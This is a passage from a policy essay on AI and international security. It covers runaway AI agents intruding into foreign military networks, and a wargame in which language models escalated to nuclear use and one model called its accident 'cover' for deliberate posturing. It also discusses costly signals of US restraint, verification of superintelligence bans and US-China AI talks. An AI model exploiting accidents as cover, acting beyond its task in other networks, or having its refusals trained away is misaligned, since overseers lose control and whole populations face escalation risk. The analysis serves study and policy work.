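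Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. China might react differently if it found an American agent inside a military network. Its investigators could perhaps trace the intrusion to an American company, but they could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered it. A denial from Washington would prove little, because a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. Chinese leaders who regard American AI companies as an arm of the state would be even harder to convince that Washington had not ordered it.

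Payne's game built in the same problem by letting only the side that suffered an accident know it was one. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games, and the models sometimes tried to take advantage of them. Claude wrote that one of its own accidents "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A government could use a real accident in the same way.

More accidental intrusions could lead a country to punish innocent governments or to stop retaliating altogether. Suppose a country retaliates when it is more than 60 per cent sure that a foreign government ordered an intrusion. If it suffers two deliberate intrusions and one accidental one each year and can't tell them apart, it will be 67 per cent sure each time. It will therefore retaliate every time, including once a year against a government that didn't order the intrusion. If the number of accidents rises to three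 a year, it will be only 40 per cent sure and won't retaliate at all. Governments can then attack it and avoid retaliation by blaming a runaway agent.

The danger of a break-in depends on what the intruder could reach. A country has time to investigate a break-in at a government website. It has less time if the intruder is an AI agent inside the network that carries its nuclear orders. Developers could reduce the danger by testing agents on machines with no connection to the outside world and keeping complete records of what each agent does. A hotline for AI incidents, such as the one the United States announced in September after talks with China, would help only if each side believed what the other said on it.

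### Could AI advice prevent mistakes?

Rendall and colleagues set out the case that powerful AI might be less prone to the emotions and limits of attention that distort human judgement, and so reduce the misperceptions that lead to war. It might also raise doubts that people would keep to themselves, as Japanese naval officers did in 1941. An AI adviser has no career to protect, although its owners could still train it to tell them what they want to hear.

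Payne's experiment gives this view some support. About two-thirds of Claude's forecasts of its rivals' moves were close to correct. In one game, the prompt warned that the rival was about to launch a nuclear attack and that hesitation meant annihilation. Claude's response cited serious gaps in the available intelligence and the risk that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to avoid. Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions, and its rival, Gemini, then backed off. A frightened government in the same position might have attacked.

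But the forecasts were least reliable when they mattered most. Shortly before a deadline, Claude mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness and lost. Rendall and colleagues add that AI learns partly from human data, so it can inherit human prejudices, and that a rival may be able to manipulate it. They also cite earlier work by Payne suggesting that an AI that assumed everyone was rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

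For now, AI is probably safer as a critic than as a source of facts. Before anyone ordered aircraft into the air, officers could have used a second system with access to the original manifest to check the evidence for the claim about the ship. That would help only if the second system didn't share the first one's errors and officers had time to consider its findings.

### Who decides to launch nuclear weapons?

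According to Jensen and colleagues, the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have each promised in some form that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. North Korea has made no such promise, and neither has Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. President Biden and President Xi jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024.

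These pledges are worth having because, in the games above, models crossed the nuclear threshold far more readily than any leader has since 1945. But the pledges are not binding, and outsiders can't easily check them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that nobody has a method for verifying that an advanced model won't make a catastrophic decision in military use. A government could also give up human control in a crisis if it feared a first strike would kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built its "dead hand" system because of that fear.

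Human control of the final decision also does not improve the information behind it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in other parts of the command system could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. If a leader has a 99 per cent chance of recognising each false warning, the chance of believing at least one is about 10 per cent after ten false warnings and about 63 per cent after a hundred. If AI produces more false warnings than people would, a government can become more likely to start a war by mistake even while keeping its promise of human control.

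Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet warning of an American attack in 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles, and he thought a real attack would involve many more. He also knew how the warning system worked and that it was new. An officer who receives a well-written report in the usual format, with no sign that a chatbot wrote it, has much less reason to hesitate.

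## What could make a promise of restraint believable?

A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage has less reason to attack if it believes the rival would never use that advantage against it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other governments of its restraint, by which they mean deciding not to threaten another country's survival, even with AI that would make it easy. The United States could practise restraint and still keep its lead in AI. It would do so for its own benefit, because a preventive war would badly harm the United States even if it won.

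### When a penalty is too small

In the model, a leading state is about to gain a decisive advantage over a rival state that fears it. An aggressive leader would gain V by dominating the rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing from doing so. Only the leader knows which kind it is. It can promise restraint and accept a penalty m for breaking its word. The rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gets its advantage and decides whether to use it.

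Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, the rival would lose 100 if it were dominated, and V is 200. Without a promise, the rival should attack if it thinks the leader is more than 20 per cent likely to be aggressive. Suppose it thinks the chance is 50 per cent.

The leader now promises restraint and faces a penalty of 50 if it breaks the promise. An aggressive leader would still gain 200 − 50 = 150 by breaking it, so it makes the promise and attacks once it has the advantage. A restrained leader makes the same promise, so the rival learns nothing from it. The rival still expects to lose 0.5 × 100 = 50 by waiting, and it attacks, although the leader may have been telling the truth.

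A penalty of 200 would prevent this war. An aggressive leader would then gain nothing by breaking its word, so the rival could safely wait even if it didn't know which kind of leader it faced. Patell and Guest prove that both kinds of leader can make and keep a promise of restraint only if m is at least as large as V.

### Which costs can expose an aggressive state?

A leader can also try to show that it is restrained by sending a costly signal. Patell and Guest use four categories of these signals from the political scientist Kai Quek.

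| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | Can it expose an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that voters would enforce | Sometimes |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a third party | Sometimes |

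Sunk costs fail to make a promise of restraint believable because an aggressive leader has more to gain from avoiding a war. In the example, a restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid a war that would cost it 20. An aggressive leader would pay up to 220, because peace also gives it the chance to gain 200, so it can match any sum a restrained leader would pay. Installment costs have the same weakness.

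Tying hands and reducible costs can expose an aggressive leader, but only if it would rather fight an early war than leave its advantage unused. It might prefer war if it expected the rival to catch up. Suppose the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint is 250. An aggressive leader that made the promise would lose 30 by keeping it, because its advantage would go unused, and 50 overall by breaking it. If it refused to promise, the rival would attack, but the leader would lose only 20, so it would refuse.

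The rival then knows what kind of leader it faces, but the result is war. If an aggressive leader would lose only 10 by not using its advantage, it would make the promise and keep it. The rival would never learn that the leader was aggressive, and there would be peace. A penalty that restrains every leader therefore prevents war better than a signal that exposes the aggressive ones.

The penalty for breaking a public pledge is weak. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, but a country with a decisive advantage might not need their cooperation. It would still lose the chance to grow rich and admired without dominating anyone. A deposit avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion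 of the leader.

### Growing gains and changing governments

Any fixed penalty could become too small. If powerful AI raised V from 200 to 2,000, an aggressive leader would forfeit the 200 that had once been enough to restrain it. A sum that seems enormous to a country today might be trivial if AI made its economy many times larger.

Governments also change. Even if the rival is sure that today's leader is restrained, Patell and Guest calculate that it should attack if the chance of the leader becoming aggressive is greater than what the rival would lose in a war divided by what it would lose by being dominated. In the example, this threshold is 20/100, or 20 per cent. If the leader had a 6 per cent chance of becoming aggressive each year, the cumulative chance would be 17 per cent after three years and 22 per cent after four. The rival would accept the promise if it expected powerful AI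 in three years but not if it expected it in four. It might also expect the leader to become more aggressive as domination came within reach.

Patell and Guest's appendix applies this calculation to a promise with a penalty large enough to restrain both kinds of leader. But that penalty would also restrain a leader that became aggressive later, unless it valued domination more than anyone had assumed. Changes of government are a bigger problem for signals that show only what today's leaders want.

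### What the United States could do with existing tools

Some measures that Patell and Guest propose need no new technology. American AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and they could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to these. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Regular diplomacy could show whether American aims were changing, although private assurances prove little because a government can give them without meaning them.

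Congress could demand more control over decisions to attack, but it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill that never passed would have required presidents to consult Congress before a "significant armed conflict". It defined this as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. An attack carried out by AI might involve no soldiers and be over within hours. Presidents can also conduct covert operations while telling only a few members of Congress.

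Patell and Guest think each of these measures would probably not be enough alone, but several together might reassure a rival. A later government could reverse most of them, though, and a rival would know this.

### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

More ambitious arrangements would punish an attack automatically or make it impossible. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then before attacking. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping a large number of American AI chips abroad indefinitely. American companies could use them remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

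An aggressive United States might try to recapture the chips. If it had a 70 per cent chance of doing so before the host destroyed them, the deposit would have to be worth about 667 to deter aggression that would gain it 200. Chips might also become cheap once AI can help make them. Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts as a deposit that would stay scarce.

American policy is moving the other way. In November 2026 President Trump said the government would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

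Another device is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The electronic locks already on American nuclear weapons prevent unauthorised use, but they don't restrain the government itself. For active shields to reassure a rival, they would have to make up most of the American arsenal, and the rival would have to be sure that nobody could remove the locks. The software would also have to recognise a real attack, even though the United States might fake one to unlock its weapons and an enemy might disguise one to keep them locked.

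A simpler lock could disable a missile if it entered a particular country's airspace. The lock would depend only on the missile's location, which is much easier to determine than who started a war. But it would also prevent retaliation against that country, so the United States would give up part of its nuclear deterrent.

Automatic penalties would use similar technology. If sensors detected an American first strike, for example, a switch could cut the power to important military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany triggered this rule in 2025 and the sanctions returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. A switch would work without anyone's cooperation, but it couldn't correct a mistake.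 An enemy could fake evidence of an American attack to shut down the data centres just before launching an attack of its own.

The United States could also try to guarantee that its AI systems would refuse to help dominate other countries. Nobody knows how to make a model refuse reliably, and anyone with a full copy of the model can cheaply train it to stop refusing. Once AI had invented a weapon, the government could also use it without the AI's help. To last, the guarantee would have to pass from each AI system to the next one it helped design, which could make dangerous systems harder to correct.

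Patell and Guest think the more ambitious devices are unlikely, because they don't expect the United States to give up so much control over its own forces today. They are also not sure it should.

### When a half-believed promise is enough

So far, the rival has been certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose instead that it sees a 70 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the leader will gain it if so, and a 60 per cent chance that the leader would then use it to dominate the rival. The chance of being dominated is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29 per cent. That is above the 20 per cent threshold, so the rival attacks. If pledges and new laws cut the last figure from 60 to 40 per cent, the total would fall to just under 20 per cent and the rival would wait, even though it still thought the leader might well be aggressive.

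However, a signal can also make an advantage look more likely. The Pentagon could share more information with Congress about secret weapons designed by AI, but Patell and Guest warn that rivals might conclude such weapons were close. If that raised the rival's first estimate from 70 to 80 per cent, the total would return to 22 per cent and the rival would attack after all.

A promise also needs to last only until the rival catches up. If the rival expects that to take five years, a deposit with a fixed return date could work, as long as the date came after the rival had caught up.

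### Staying equal, or not building superintelligence

States could agree that nobody will get a decisive advantage, rather than promise not to use one. *Superintelligence Strategy* favours keeping rivals' capabilities balanced. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that states should not build superintelligence at all.

To keep a balance, each government would have to keep track of how good the other's best systems were, including unreleased ones. Chips that enforce agreed limits might help, but their proponents think they could take several years to develop. Close rivals may also cut corners on safety if even a small lead would be decisive, as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

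A ban on superintelligence would not require governments to compare their systems so precisely, but each would have to be confident that the other had no secret project. Patell and Guest note that checking for one could require intrusive tracking of computing power. As algorithms improved, developers would need fewer chips to break the ban, so inspectors would have to look for ever smaller data centres.

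How good the inspections have to be depends on what a cheat could gain. Suppose a government that gets caught loses 50, and one that escapes detection gains G. To deter cheating, inspectors must catch it with a probability of more than

G / (G + 50).

If cheating on a balance gave a country a small lead worth 20, inspectors would need to catch 29 per cent of cheats. They would need to catch 80 per cent if secretly building superintelligence were worth 200, and about 98 per cent if it were worth 2,000. A small lead could also grow into a large one, which would make cheating on a balance more attractive.

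A ban that took effect early would give inspectors more chances to find a secret project, because the project would take longer to finish. If inspectors had, for illustration, a 40 per cent chance of finding a project each year, they would find 87 per cent of those that took four years but only 40 per cent of those that took one. This supports MIRI's case for drawing a red line well before superintelligence is within reach.

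Patell and Guest don't claim that restraint is better than either alternative. One practical advantage of restraint is that the United States could begin without China's agreement. Rivals would still have to check the most convincing forms of restraint, such as active shields and limits on what AI systems will do, and those checks could be as intrusive as the ones for a ban.

### What the United States and China have agreed

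China and the United States have begun talks about AI, mainly about accidents. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next day, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name doesn't limit the talks to superintelligence.

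*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that China's refers to an "AI Dialogue". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The disagreement over a name matters little in itself, but the two governments would also need to agree on what counts as an incident.

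In Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts suggested what the channel might include. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thought one likely case was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

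In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were setting up a channel for talks on AI. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). On 16 November the US government tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, and three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

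Bessent described what Trump and Xi agreed in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An automatic missile defence would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a less specific account, in which Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

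On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ reported that he gave no details. In late November it was still unclear whether the two sides had held the dialogue session planned for that month.

Nothing in these accounts limits what either country could do with a decisive advantage. Much may also depend on who is in office. Trump, who has two years left as president, told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

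Before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan (2026) pointed out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September plans would not slow AI development or change the balance of power, and that they included no way to verify or enforce anything. She therefore saw them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. Such steps could help after a runaway AI agent caused damage, but they would do little to reassure a government that feared deliberate domination.

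### What hotlines and inspections achieved in the Cold War

During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. The two governments opened a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline, in August 1963. They first used it in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the USS *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft towards the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders why. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped advancing into Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast.

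The hotline gave Johnson a quick way to prevent a misunderstanding, but it could carry threats just as quickly. Such a line also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

Inspections came later, in 1986, when 35 countries agreed in Stockholm to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops and to admit inspectors within 36 hours of a request. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the following August. The rules made it harder to disguise preparations for an invasion. We can't tell how much they reduced the risk of war, because relations were already improving under Mikhail Gorbachev. That improvement may also be why the Soviet Union accepted inspectors.

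The rules also had an important gap, since they would not have required NATO to announce Able Archer 83, which involved few troops. A channel for AI incidents could have a similar gap if it covered only events that cause damage. A company that built a far better AI researcher would have harmed nobody, but the news might frighten a rival government more than an attack on a hospital would.

Finding a violation did not always end it quickly. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a 1972 treaty on missile defence did not allow one. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. They let American congressmen visit in 1987, but admitted the violation only in 1989. The United States could safely wait six years because the radar was unfinished and could not have won a war by itself. If a secret AI project could give a country a decisive advantage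 within months, its rivals would have far less time to argue about what they had found.
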